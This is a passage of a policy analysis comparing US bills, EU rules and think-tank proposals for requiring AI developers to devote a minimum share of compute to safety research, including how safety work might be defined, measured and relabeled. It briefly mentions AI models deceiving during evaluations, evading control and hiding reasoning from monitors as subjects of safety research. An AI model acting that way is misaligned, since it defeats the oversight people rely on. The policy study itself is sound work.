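The most important change adds "cyber weapon" to the list of weapons. The bill's definition, unlike California's, would probably cover a large attack that a human hacker directs, if the model helped develop or release a cyber weapon and that help was not publicly available. Research on stopping models from helping human hackers would then fit a floor tied to catastrophic risk much more easily. However, the bill does not define "cyber weapon", and a company might argue that a stolen password and a few ordinary commands are not one.

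The bill defines an "assessment" as a review by a licensed independent verification organization of whether a very large developer's framework and precautions are adequate. A company's own tests don't meet this definition, yet the bill also uses the word for the developer's own work, such as when it requires a report on each assessment of catastrophic risk under the company's framework. This could easily mislead a drafter. If a member added a minimum spending requirement for "assessment and research", the defined meaning would let the company count the verifier's fees but not the salaries of its own red team.

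Verifiers have to judge whether a developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. This settles a question that California left open, since a very unlikely disaster can now matter if it is large enough. But it also lets benefits pay for danger. Take a model with expected benefits of $50 billion and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage:

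$$0.001 \times \$10\ \text{trillion} = \$10\ \text{billion} < \$50\ \text{billion}$$

With these invented figures, the model passes without any mitigation, even if a cheap safeguard would remove most of the risk. The bill does not specify whose benefits count or how to value a death. A fixed research share would work differently, because a company could not reduce it by making its product more useful.

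The bill's definition of a critical safety incident is broader than California's. It covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model even if nobody is hurt, so the developer would probably have had to report the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face within 72 hours. The bill keeps California's exemption for deception during evaluations and, like California's law, does not define an evaluation.

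Regulators would supply much of the missing detail. The July text directs a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to issue minimum requirements for developers' frameworks within 180 days. The earlier draft would have let the Commerce Department set the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of frameworks, and Bullock values this kind of power more than almost anything else in that draft. He notes that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a framework that gives only a cursory account of its precautions.

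There is a fair argument that the Under Secretary could use this power to make a framework state how much the company spends on safety research, because the framework has to cover internal governance and the listed subjects are only a minimum for the regulations. Requiring the company to spend a particular percentage on safety research would be much harder to defend. Writing about a different gap in the earlier draft, Bullock warns that courts have recently been skeptical of agencies that read broad grants of power generously.

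Supporters see the lack of technical detail as a strength. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*, praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law, since both models and good practice will change. Critics want more control over the result. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which called SB 53 inadequate as a federal standard, gives the bill a mixed review. King's argument is sound for the choice of tests, which may be out of date in a year, but weaker for the categories in a spending floor, which have to stay fairly stable to allow comparison from year to year.

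### Compute, capability and spending

The FRONTIER Act keeps the state laws' threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The Under Secretary must review it at least every two years, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", but may only raise it. This restriction is odd, because if better methods let a developer train an equally dangerous model with less compute, the sensible response is to lower the threshold.

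If a dangerous ability took 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 and the requirement halved every year, it would take 10²⁶ in 2028. The threshold covers only models above 10²⁶, so by then a developer could build a model with that ability without becoming a frontier developer, and the Under Secretary would have no power to act.

The Secure AI Act defines frontier models by what they can do. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a model is covered if it "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on tasks that pose serious risks. Biden's 2023 order used similar wording but required any modification to be easy. The bill's phrase, as King & Spalding quote it, does not, so a model that would need a year of further training might qualify. A risk board at NIST would develop the technical evaluations for applying the standard and reassess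 them periodically.

Developers of covered models would have to give the National Security Agency access at least 21 days before release, along with the weights and the software needed to run them. Developers that fail to do so could face penalties of at least $100,000 a day. The government could not block the release or order changes, so the Act would make the voluntary access under Executive Order 14409 mandatory without creating a licensing requirement.

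A definition based on capability stays accurate as a description of danger for longer than one based on compute, provided that the board keeps its tests current. It has a practical drawback for a minimum safety research requirement, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. A company that finishes training in November and learns in December that its model is covered can't go back and do eleven months of safety research. With a compute threshold, the company can work out whether its model will be covered before training starts.

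The FRONTIER Act's spending tiers may suit a floor better than either. A large frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in "AI-related development expenditures" over the previous 36 months. For a very large one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. A floor would divide a company's budget, which usually doesn't shrink when the company learns to train models more cheaply. However, the tiers apply only to companies that have already passed the compute threshold, so a floor that used them would have to drop that threshold or let the regulator lower it.

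### The development-expenditure test

AI-related development expenditures are amounts a company pays or incurs that are "attributable to artificial intelligence development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation". They count regardless of how the company treats them in its financial reports or tax returns.

That last condition matters because accountants usually record salaries as a cost in the year staff do the work, but spread the cost of long-lived equipment over the years of its use. If a developer buys $1.5 billion of training chips and spreads the cost evenly over five years, its accounts show $300 million a year. Over three years that comes to $900 million, which is below the $1 billion threshold, but the FRONTIER Act would count the full $1.5 billion.

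This figure could work well as the total against which a law measures a safety share. It covers the work of making models more capable and appears to leave out the cost of serving customers, much as a floor on research compute would. It also includes evaluation and security, so a company can't shrink the total by moving staff into those departments.

The incentives are also the same under a threshold and a floor, whereas for testing a floor reverses them. A company near the FRONTIER Act's threshold wants its expenditure figure to be low, and so would a company whose safety quota was a percentage of that figure. A definition written to stop companies from hiding expenditure would therefore also be useful in a floor, though companies would have more reason to dispute it. A company that spends $20 billion has no reason to argue about $500 million when the threshold is $10 billion, but under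 a 5 percent floor, counting that $500 million would require another $25 million of safety research.

Many of the arguments would be about shared equipment, because the bill doesn't explain how much of a data center is "attributable" to development if the company also uses it to serve customers. A model statute by Dean W. Ball instead counts spending that standard US accounting rules recognize and that is "predominantly attributable" to frontier AI research and development, excluding some general overhead. Companies already keep such accounts, and auditors check them. But the word "predominantly" may let a small difference in use decide whether the full cost counts. If a $4 billion data center is used for development 55 percent of the time, its whole cost might count, while at 45 percent perhaps none of it would. The FRONTIER Act's wording allows the cost to be split in proportion to use,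 which is fairer but requires usage records.

The test also covers too many kinds of AI, because it counts spending on more than frontier models and combines a company's spending with that of its affiliates. For a company that also sells advertising or cars, the total could include systems that rank ads or help with parking. This is harmless when the test only measures a company's size, but if it were used to set a minimum for safety research, such a company would have to do more than a specialist laboratory with the same frontier program.

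Timing is also difficult, because counting chips when the company pays for them makes the total jump. For example, a developer might spend $2 billion a year on development, including $300 million on safety research, and buy $6 billion of chips in the first year.

| Period | Development spending | Safety research | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $8 billion | $0.3 billion | 3.75% |
| Year 2 | $2 billion | $0.3 billion | 15% |
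| Year 3 | $2 billion | $0.3 billion | 15% |
| All three years | $12 billion | $0.9 billion | 7.5% |

The company's safety work stays the same throughout, but the company would miss a 5 percent floor in the first year and reach three times the floor in the next two. A floor could avoid most of this problem by using a 36-month window, as the FRONTIER Act does. A developer that rented its chips would have a steadier total anyway.

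Some safety research might fall outside the total, because the list of activities includes evaluation but not research. A mathematician who studies whether any training method could guarantee honesty is arguably not developing, training or evaluating anything, and a grant to a university might not qualify either. The numerator could then include money that the denominator leaves out. A floor statute would have to add safety research to the total or accept a slightly inflated ratio.

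The developer would not have to publish the figure or routinely send it to the government. The July text requires each large developer to file a registration statement listing its owners, addresses and contacts, but not its spending. The test could still supply a workable denominator if a reporting duty and a rule for shared equipment were added. It is a better starting point than the compute figures in the other laws, which mostly measure the training of a single model. It would not help identify the safety research in the numerator.

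A developer that just qualifies as very large spends an average of about $3.3 billion a year. Even 3% of that is about $100 million, as much as the Great American AI Act would have authorized for all of CAISI.

### Limits on inputs in the SAFE AI Act

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three newest bills, partly because it deals directly with the pace of development. The bill would let CAISI require companies to set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". In its ordinary sense, "inputs" includes compute, money and staff.

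Of the five bills, this one comes closest to setting a minimum for safety research, though it would work by limiting capability research. Such a limit raises safety's share if the amount of safety research stays the same. CAISI might try to express the limit as a ratio. If a company could use no more than 19 chip-hours on capability research for each chip-hour of safety research, safety would get at least 5 percent of the combined total. A developer would presumably object that a power to limit development is not a power to require research. The objection has some force, since the company could comply by doing less of both.

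A cap that exempts safety research would also need a boundary between safety and capability work. A company close to its cap would have a reason to relabel capability projects as safety work, just as a company short of a safety quota would. Including safety research in the cap would remove that reason, but it would also discourage the work a floor is supposed to increase.

The sponsors present the bill mainly as a set of guardrails. Jacobs argues that no industry should police itself, and Maloy argues that companies should show they have "done their homework" before wide release. Hashim and colleagues object mainly to the bill's delays. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would be delayed for 18 months.

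### What would happen to the state definitions

The Great American AI Act would have preempted (overridden) for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development meant what a developer does with a model before deployment, including training it and evaluating whether it meets safety thresholds. A state research floor would very likely have been preempted, since it would tell developers how to divide their resources before deployment.

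The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override state measures including Illinois's SB 315. Bullock's contrary reading is more convincing. He expected the draft to override the three state frontier laws and thought a court would probably extend the override to others, though he acknowledged that no earlier statute had used the phrase "specifically regulating".

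The argument for overriding state laws is that developers sell the same model in every state. Londono (2026) calls a patchwork of state rules costly, confusing and self-defeating in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute on a different Senate plan. Opponents fear that weaker federal laws would replace working state laws. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the Great American AI Act within hours, according to DLA Piper. In September, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups asked Senate leaders for binding federal standards, mandatory independent audits and continued freedom for states to go further. Bullock would have accepted the loss of the three frontier laws in return for strong federal equivalents, but thought the draft would do more harm than good because its override went much further.

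The July version of the FRONTIER Act narrowed the override so that it covered only state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing organization, welcomed the change in a statement that Capitol Releases reproduces. Under that version, a state could perhaps have required a minimum share of safety research, since such a rule falls into none of those categories. But it might not have been able to make developers publish the figures or hire an auditor to check them.

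An override would leave California's definition of catastrophic risk in the state's code but stop the state from enforcing the duties that use it. Courts would then have little occasion to interpret that definition, while federal judges interpreted the nearly identical one in the federal act. If the override were temporary, California's wording would come back into use unchanged when it ended, even if Congress had amended the federal version in the meantime.

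The revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act would all leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Jacobs describes her bill as "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning that states may set stricter standards. State and federal definitions would then both apply, so a developer might have to treat a model helping a human hacker as a catastrophic risk in its federal paperwork but not in its California framework.

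If Congress and a state both adopted research floors, it would be harder to tell which law was stronger, because the answer could depend on how much of its compute a company uses for research. Suppose the federal floor were 3 percent of all compute and the state floor were 5 percent of research compute. The company in Gan's model uses 55 percent of its compute for research, so the state floor would require 2.75 percent of its total compute, less than the federal floor. For a company that used 80 percent of its compute for research, the state floor would require 4 percent of the total, more than the federal floor.

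## The proposal for a minimum share of compute for safety research

The most concrete proposal for a minimum share comes from outside any legislature. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed that the US government require each leading AI company to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for "transparent" safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. A company could also meet the safety share by donating compute to safety nonprofits.

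The group calls the plan tentative, offers the percentages as examples, and says it worked out its ideas in about a week. It wants to slow AI development around when AI can do all of a company's software engineering, a milestone it calls Automated Coder. The minimums would slow development without leaving chips idle. In the same post, the group also suggests a temporary pause, a rule that only models at least nine months old may help with AI research, and a ceiling on the risk each company may create. It considers the risk ceiling the best of these in principle, but the ceiling would need risk assessors of a quality that may not exist yet.

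A company could meet even the customer minimum on paper by selling computing time to a friendly firm, which would use it to generate training data and sell the data back. The proposal would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on customers' data.

### Publication in place of a definition

The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very hard to tell safety research from capability research. Companies know much more about their own work than a regulator does, and most projects are probably a mixture anyway. The proposal tries to make the distinction matter less:

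1. The company runs jobs on the safety share of its compute and keeps full records of them.
2. It publishes the results of every job, and all the code except for types exempted in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture.
3. Researchers who want to withhold more apply to outside auditors, who decide case by case. The auditors can see the full records and must make sure that any capability progress is published.
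4. To check compliance, the auditors mainly confirm that the company has published the work. They do not have to rule on whether each project was safety research.
5. The minimum starts at about 5 percent. The government adjusts the rules until they seem to produce safety progress without much capability progress, then raises the minimum to something like 25 percent.

Competition would discourage companies from using this share for capability research, because a company that did so would pay for all the compute and give the results to its rivals. The group credits the idea to Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher.

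The cost of the compute is probably a weaker deterrent than this suggests. Under a compulsory minimum, the company has to use the compute anyway, so it only has to choose the published project that would benefit it most. Suppose a capability project would earn a company $3 million after publication, but rivals who copied the method would take $4 million of its business. The company would lose $1 million overall, so it would do better to run a safety project worth $500,000. If the method mainly suited the company's own chips, rivals might take only $1 million, and the company would choose the capability project because it would be worth $2 million. A developer that already releases its models openly would have even less to lose by publishing.

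Publication also doesn't show that a project is about safety. A company could count a study of crop yields toward the minimum and publish all of it, since the study would give rivals no advantage in AI. Outsiders would notice, and a regulator could object because the rule uses the word "safety", but would then be arguing about the definition again. A low starting minimum limits the damage. The group wants it low enough that the policy would still be acceptable if companies effectively used all of that compute for capability research.

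### The group's doubts and its alternative

The group worries that too much transparency would make safety research less useful. If companies had to publish every line of code and every intermediate result, they might keep their production code and best algorithms out of safety experiments. The exemptions are meant as a compromise, and the group says it is unsure how much they should cover.

The proposal also acknowledges that genuine safety research can make models more capable. Its forecasts assume that spending 25 percent of compute on safety research advances capability as much as spending another 5 percent on capability research would. This brings effective capability research to 10 percent of compute, twice the official share.

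The post describes an alternative that the group considers competitive with its main proposal. The company could keep its safety research private, but auditors would verify that the compute was going to safety research. They would also estimate how much the company would gain by building any capability insights into its leading models, and the minimum share would depend on that estimate. The post gives no formula, but one possibility is a discount. If auditors judged that a fifth of the benefit went to capability, a company would have to devote 25 percent of its compute to safety research to get credit for 20 percent.

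This version would suit research on production models much better. But it requires auditors to make the judgment that the publication rule is designed to avoid, and to estimate the value of ideas before anyone has used them.

### Do safety scores just follow capability?

If the improvements that make models more capable also raised their safety scores, compute reserved for safety research could go to ordinary development. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how closely safety scores track capability. They combined each model's results on 12 benchmarks of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, into a single capability score. For the 26 chat models in the study, that score captured about 71 percent of the variation in those benchmark results. The researchers then calculated how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their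 ranking on each safety benchmark.

On this scale, 100 percent means more capable models always score as safer, and −100 percent means they always score as less safe.

| Benchmark | Intended to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Reading long texts, for research on supervising stronger models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
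| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GCG attacks | Resistance to automated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding social stereotypes | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology section | Lack of knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that scores on the SAT and ACT mathematics tests, which are meant to measure the same thing, have a correlation of 81.5 percent. Scores on around half the safety benchmarks they examined were closely correlated with general capability. A company could raise its scores on those benchmarks by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as safety progress, which the paper calls "safetywashing".

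Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right, and its correlation with accuracy depends on how it is scored. Across language models, that correlation was 95.5 percent under the Brier score, a common measure, but 20.1 percent under root mean square calibration error. The Brier score rewards accurate answers as well as well-judged confidence, so a statute that counted "work to improve calibration" as safety research would need to specify the measure.

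The paper also explains why capability work gets a safety label. People assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research, companies want good publicity, and academics want grants. A legal quota would add a stronger motive than any of these.

Later studies found more mixed results. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Model rankings on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior were often more closely related to rankings on capability tests than to each other. One bias test has items like this: Maria and John often go to the gym, so who is strong? The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly, and accuracy on this test tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks. The results held for models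 released both before and after October 2024.

Refusal was an exception, because models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones that looked suspicious. These tests therefore measured something other than general ability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found a similar trade-off among 134 models and concluded that eight safety benchmarks measured three distinct abilities. For AI agents, *PropensityBench* (2025) reported a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and safe behavior, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

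Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that the correlation between safety scores and general capability can depend heavily on the metric. They use R-Judge, a test in which models decide whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Scores that gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with a standard test of general knowledge, but scores for recognizing safe records alone had a correlation of only 0.16. A program that always answered "unsafe" would get a headline score of 0.69, better than five of the 21 models. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found significant shortcomings in the field as a whole.

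This is good evidence against using benchmark scores to decide what counts towards the minimum share, but weaker evidence that nobody can separate safety research from capability research. The proposal depends on whether safety research makes models more capable. All these studies compare finished models, so they can only show that more capable models score better on safety tests. Ren and colleagues also left out research on models' inner workings, which is on almost every official list of safety topics, because it had no well-established benchmarks.

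### A method that served both ends

The history of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is more direct evidence. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model is trained to produce answers that the second scores highly. According to *Security practices in AI development* (2025), RLHF began as a way to train agents in games and physics simulators with less human feedback. It became the main method for aligning language models with what people want. A later variant, which replaces the preference model with automatic checks of the answers, improves mathematical ability.

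*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) classes RLHF as a safety technique but points out that it is also commercially valuable. RLHF makes models more helpful and less likely to insult customers, which companies would want even if they were not worried about catastrophe. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes RLHF as the core of the success of ChatGPT and its predecessor InstructGPT.

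Whether RLHF was capability research depends partly on what "capability" means. The same 2026 paper cites evidence that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses abilities it already has. On that view, RLHF added little capability, and a developer could have counted all of it as safety research. But RLHF also turned models that were awkward to use into a product that millions of people wanted, so an auditor who looked at sales would have counted it as capability research.

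OpenAI published the InstructGPT method, so the work would probably have counted under the AI Futures Project's rule. Publication also gave every rival a better way to build chatbots. Publishing capability research makes the research less profitable for the company that does it, but may speed up everyone else.

### Gan's model and the cost of spillover

Gan models what happens when safety research also advances capability. The model covers one company over 18 months, from the Automated Coder milestone to an AI that outperforms top human experts. The company starts by giving 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The danger of losing control of AI rises as models become more capable, while safety research builds knowledge that reduces the danger from then on. A regulator tries to minimise the probability of catastrophe, but can't reduce customers'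 services by more than a fixed amount or delay any capability milestone by more than a year.

Extra safety compute has diminishing returns. At the original split, half of what the company learns requires no dedicated compute, for example because it comes from studying models already in use. Doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent therefore raises the rate of learning by only about a fifth.

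In the cases with spillover, each unit of safety compute also counts as 0.2 units of capability research. This is the same ratio as in the AI Futures Project's forecast, where 25 percent for safety did the work of 5 percent for capability. If $x$ is the share of compute for capability research and $s$ is the share for safety research, the pace of capability progress compared with the original split is

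$$\left(\frac{x + 0.2s}{0.50 + 0.2 \times 0.05}\right)^{1/2}$$

for a given amount of compute and a given level of capability. With the AI Futures Project's split of 5 percent for capability and 25 percent for safety, this comes to about 0.44. Without spillover the figure would be 0.32. In this model the proposal would slow progress a great deal either way, but spillover would undo part of the slowdown.

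Gan models a rule that keeps capability research at 50 percent and raises safety research to 14.5 percent by taking compute from customers. The rule cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 58.1 percent without spillover and to 58.7 percent with it, so faster capability progress adds only about 0.6 points. But spillover also brings customers better models sooner, which makes up for some of the services they lost. A regulator who knew this could require more safety research within the same limit and bring the probability down to about 53.2 percent. Most of the large penalty that Gan reports for spillover comes from not requiring this additional research.

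In Gan's model, spillover is a reason to set a higher minimum, because the regulator caps the loss to customers and doesn't object to fast progress as such. The AI Futures Project wants to slow progress down, so for its purposes spillover is a drawback.

The model can also be used to compare taking the compute from customers with taking it from capability research. For small increases in safety research, customers are the better source if they can quickly use the compute that capability research will eventually free. Once capability research takes up more than about 64 percent of compute, it becomes the better source regardless of how much customers can use. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. This suggests cutting capability research, though the figure also includes free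 users and internal use. The 70 percent minimum for customers in the AI Futures Project's plan would also require the compute to come from capability research.

When customers pay, the best rule Gan found starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research and reduces the share as models improve. It lowers the probability of catastrophe to 51 percent, compared with 57.7 percent for the best constant share. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, would start with a low share and raise it. The two schedules may be compatible, because the group wants to test a minimum of 5 to 20 percent before AI automates coding, and Gan's 18 months begin once coding is automated.

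All these probabilities depend on assumed risks. Gan took the 75 percent, the 18 months and other key judgments from the AI Futures Project's worked example, so his paper is not independent support for the group's proposal. If the starting probability is 25 percent, the front-loaded rule lowers it to about 14 percent. The model also assumes that the regulator can see what compute is used for and enforce the split, which presupposes the definition that a real statute would have to supply.

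### Objections to counting what companies publish

Some safety findings, such as new ways to extract weapon instructions from a model, are dangerous to publish. The AI Futures Project would let auditors approve redactions, which should handle clear cases. This works less well when a finding is both dangerous and a capability advance, such as a better way to make a model find software vulnerabilities. Auditors would have a good reason to keep the finding secret but also an instruction to make sure it is made public. For every request for secrecy, they would also have to recognize capability progress, a distinction the rule was meant to avoid.

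Foreign competitors could read the published work too. The group argues that slower US progress would also slow Chinese companies, because they would have less capable US models to copy and fewer algorithms to steal. It has recommended making all AI research public under an international agreement, an idea that Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* supports. But the group thinks it would be less desirable for the United States to do this alone, so it limits the domestic rule to safety research.

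The group's own worry about production models is harder to answer. Suppose a company wants to know whether its newest model hides its reasoning from a monitor. The most informative experiment uses that model, its real monitor and the company's own training code. A cheaper experiment uses a small model that outsiders already have. Under the publication rule, an hour of either counts equally, but publishing the first would show competitors how the company works. The exemption for architecture helps, but training methods can be just as valuable. A company might still run the first experiment outside the quota because it needs the answer, but it would then get no credit for what may be its most useful safety work.

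A compute quota also rewards volume, so a company that is short of its quota could rerun old experiments and publish the results. It might be embarrassed when readers saw that the work was pointless, and it could instead donate the compute to a nonprofit with better ideas. But the basic rule would still count the pointless work. Rewarding results by a fixed score would be easy to game, as the program that always answers "unsafe" shows. A panel of outside scientists who could reject worthless projects might do better, though it would involve more discretion and more disputes.

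One reader of the AI Futures Project's post wrote that METR's work at Anthropic is the best example of auditors having the access of an employee, but that Anthropic can withdraw this access at any time. Another replied that bank examiners have had a legal right of entry for decades, which suggests that a statute could solve the problem. A third wanted part of the safety allocation to go to research on the welfare of AI systems, including whether training causes states that resemble distress. This research would give rivals little advantage and be easy to publish, so the publication rule is no reason to exclude it, but someone would still have to decide whether it counts as safety research.

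### Moving resources only after a threshold

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes moving resources only when there is evidence of danger. Experts would first specify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff away from that work. These could go to spreading the benefits of existing AI, for instance by serving more customers. They could also go to making further automation safer, through research on models or stronger defenses in society.

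The report argues that near-term policies should meet five conditions. They should target only work that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and be worth having even if the feared risks never appear. They should also not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that others could easily misuse. A permanent minimum share of compute for safety research would have trouble targeting only dangerous work, because it applies to every large developer regardless of what its models can do. It might do better at protecting cautious companies, since they would no longer fall behind rivals that neglected safety.

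This approach does not guarantee safety research a share of compute. A company that crossed a threshold could satisfy the plan by moving all its compute to customer service. The definition of safety research matters less as a result, because a project that did not qualify as safety research might still qualify as a useful application. The difficult category to define would instead be "the highest-risk internal R&D automation", and companies would have an incentive to describe their work as something else.

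In its report, the Institute for Progress recommends that the Commerce Department's CAISI prepare guidelines on, among other things, the right allocation of resources between capability research and work on monitoring, control and alignment. The guidelines would also explain how to move researchers and compute while keeping companies commercially viable. The institute does not yet ask anyone to commit to the guidelines.

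Waiting has an advantage if the danger turns out to be small, since companies will not have used a quarter of their compute for safety research. But if the danger is real, the delay could be harmful. Research teams take time to build, and in Gan's model early knowledge is more valuable because it reduces all the risk that follows. The report itself considers a future in which large jumps in capability arrive every week or every day, which would leave little time to change a laboratory's priorities after a warning.

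The government would also need to know how companies divided their compute before the alarm. The Institute for Progress wants companies to publish a breakdown voluntarily and opposes a legal duty to do so. It suggests categories for several kinds of training, other research and development, and commercial use, but none for safety research.

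## How much of one developer's work each definition would count

The table compares the enacted and official definitions as of December 2026. A term that names a risk fails the first of the five tests, so the other four don't apply to it. Executive Order 14409 has no row because it defines none of these activities.

| Term | Names | Legal job | Present force | Reaches research? | Keeps out capability work? | Measurable? | Resists relabeling? |
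|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI red-teaming, 2023 US order | Activity | Decided which test results companies reported | None since January 2025 | Barely | No | Partly | No |
| Systemic risk, EU AI Act | Risk | Decides which models carry extra duties | In force | – | – | – | – |
| Adversarial testing, EU AI Act | Activity | Duty to test | In force | Barely | Mostly | Only with added rules | Partly |
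| Model evaluation, EU code | Activity | One way to show compliance | Voluntary | Partly | No | Partly | Better than most |
| Safety mitigations, EU code | Activity | One way to show compliance | Voluntary | Partly | Weakly | Poorly | Weakly |
| Catastrophic risk, three US states | Risk | Sets the subject of frameworks and reports | California now; New York and Illinois from January 2027 | – | – | – | – |
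| "Manage, assess, and mitigate", three US states | Activity | Says what a framework is for | As above, but Illinois frameworks from 2028 | Partly | No | Poorly | No |
| Research areas, UK agenda of 2025 | Activity | None; guides a public institute | Never binding | Yes | Partly | No | No |

No term passes all five tests. The only one that clearly reaches research has never bound a developer.

### Published comparisons of the laws

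The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) calls the California and New York definitions of catastrophic risk identical. METR (2026) lists the same scope for Illinois, and its starting dates match those in the table. METR compares the laws on frameworks, audits, security, model evaluation and several other subjects. CSIS found four obligations in all nine of the bills and frameworks it compared: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. Neither METR nor CSIS lists a duty to do safety research.

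These summaries are less reliable on exact wording. In the Future of Privacy Forum's chart, the model's unsupervised act need only be "a crime" or a cyberattack, but California's statute lists murder, assault, extortion and theft. In METR's table, any injury counts toward the threshold of 50, but the statute counts only serious ones. Neither error affects the example below, but either could mislead someone who drafts from the summaries instead of the statute.

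METR and CSIS differ more over Europe. METR's table lists only the four risks that every signatory of the EU code must assess. CSIS describes a wider European approach that includes violations of rights and harm to the environment, partly because it compares the American definition of catastrophic risk with the European definition of a serious incident. The European definition determines what a company must report after something goes wrong, and a single death is enough to meet it, so the comparison exaggerates the gap between the American and European approaches.

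CSIS is still right that the European rules reach further, since the code covers more than the four compulsory risks. But a company's lawyer could cite CSIS to support a broad reading of the code, and an auditor could cite METR to support a narrow one.

### One quarter's compute

Suppose a developer uses 1,000 units of compute in a quarter, and its largest model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. That model is big enough for every law in the table. A 5 percent floor would require the developer to use at least 50 of those units on qualifying activity.

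On a narrow reading, work counts only if the definition's words clearly cover it, as a skeptical auditor would require. On a broad reading, work counts if the company's lawyers could reasonably argue that it does. "Yes" means the work counts on both readings, and "broad" means it counts only on the broad one.

| Activity | Units | 2023 US order | California | EU code | UK agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
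| Pre-release tests for help with biological weapons | 15 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Broad |
| Red-teaming a consumer product | 10 | Yes | Broad | Broad | Broad |
| Tests for discriminatory output | 5 | Yes | No | Broad | No |
| Research into models' internal workings | 20 | No | No | Broad | Yes |
| Training that makes a model both safer and more useful | 50 | No | Broad | Broad | Broad |
| Running misuse filters | 40 | No | Broad | Broad | No |
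| Securing model weights | 5 | No | Broad | Broad | No |
| General capability benchmarks | 30 | Broad | No | Broad | No |
| Other work | 825 | No | No | No | No |
| Narrow total | | 30 (3%) | 15 (1.5%) | 15 (1.5%) | 20 (2%) |
| Broad total | | 60 (6%) | 120 (12%) | 175 (17.5%) | 95 (9.5%) |

### The 2023 US order: 3 or 6 percent

The order's definition of AI red-teaming would count all three kinds of test, for a total of 15 + 10 + 5 = 30 units. There is little doubt about any of them, because the definition gives "discriminatory outputs" as an example of what red teams look for and covers consumer products as well as dangerous models.

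The dispute would be about the benchmarks. A company could argue that a mathematics benchmark reveals a model's "limitations", another of the definition's examples, and so reach 60 units. The best reply is that section 4.1 of the same order, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), calls for benchmarks of AI capabilities in one paragraph and red-teaming guidelines in the next, which suggests that the drafters considered them separate. That is a decent argument, but the word "limitations" in the definition would still support the company.

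### California: 1.5 or 12 percent

California's phrase "manage, assess, and mitigate" applies only to catastrophic risks. A strict auditor would count the 15 units of weapons tests and might count nothing else, because most of what a misuse filter blocks, such as spam and petty fraud, could not kill or injure 50 people.

The company would answer that the same filter also blocks questions about nerve agents, that its training makes the model less likely to evade control, and that its product red team checks for both problems. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) reproduces the ten subjects that a framework must cover, including the security of unreleased model weights. The broad total is therefore 15 + 10 + 50 + 40 + 5 = 120 units.

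The narrow reading is hardest to defend in excluding weight security, since the statute mentions it. Including the 5 weight-security units would bring the narrow total to 2 percent.

The 12 percent figure could rise, because the developer can amend its own framework. If it listed general benchmarks as an early warning and research into internal workings as a check for loss of control, the total would reach 17 percent. The discrimination tests seem to be the only work that could not be made to count this way.

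### The EU code: 1.5 or 17.5 percent

The narrow figure includes only the 15 units of weapons tests. It applies if a floor statute takes only the term "model evaluation" from the code and the auditor accepts only work on the four compulsory risks.

The broad figure assumes that the statute borrows the whole of "systemic risk assessment and mitigation". The company could then find some support for each remaining item in the text by Samwald and colleagues:

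- Red-teaming a consumer product: a signatory that builds products on its own model must monitor the model inside those products.
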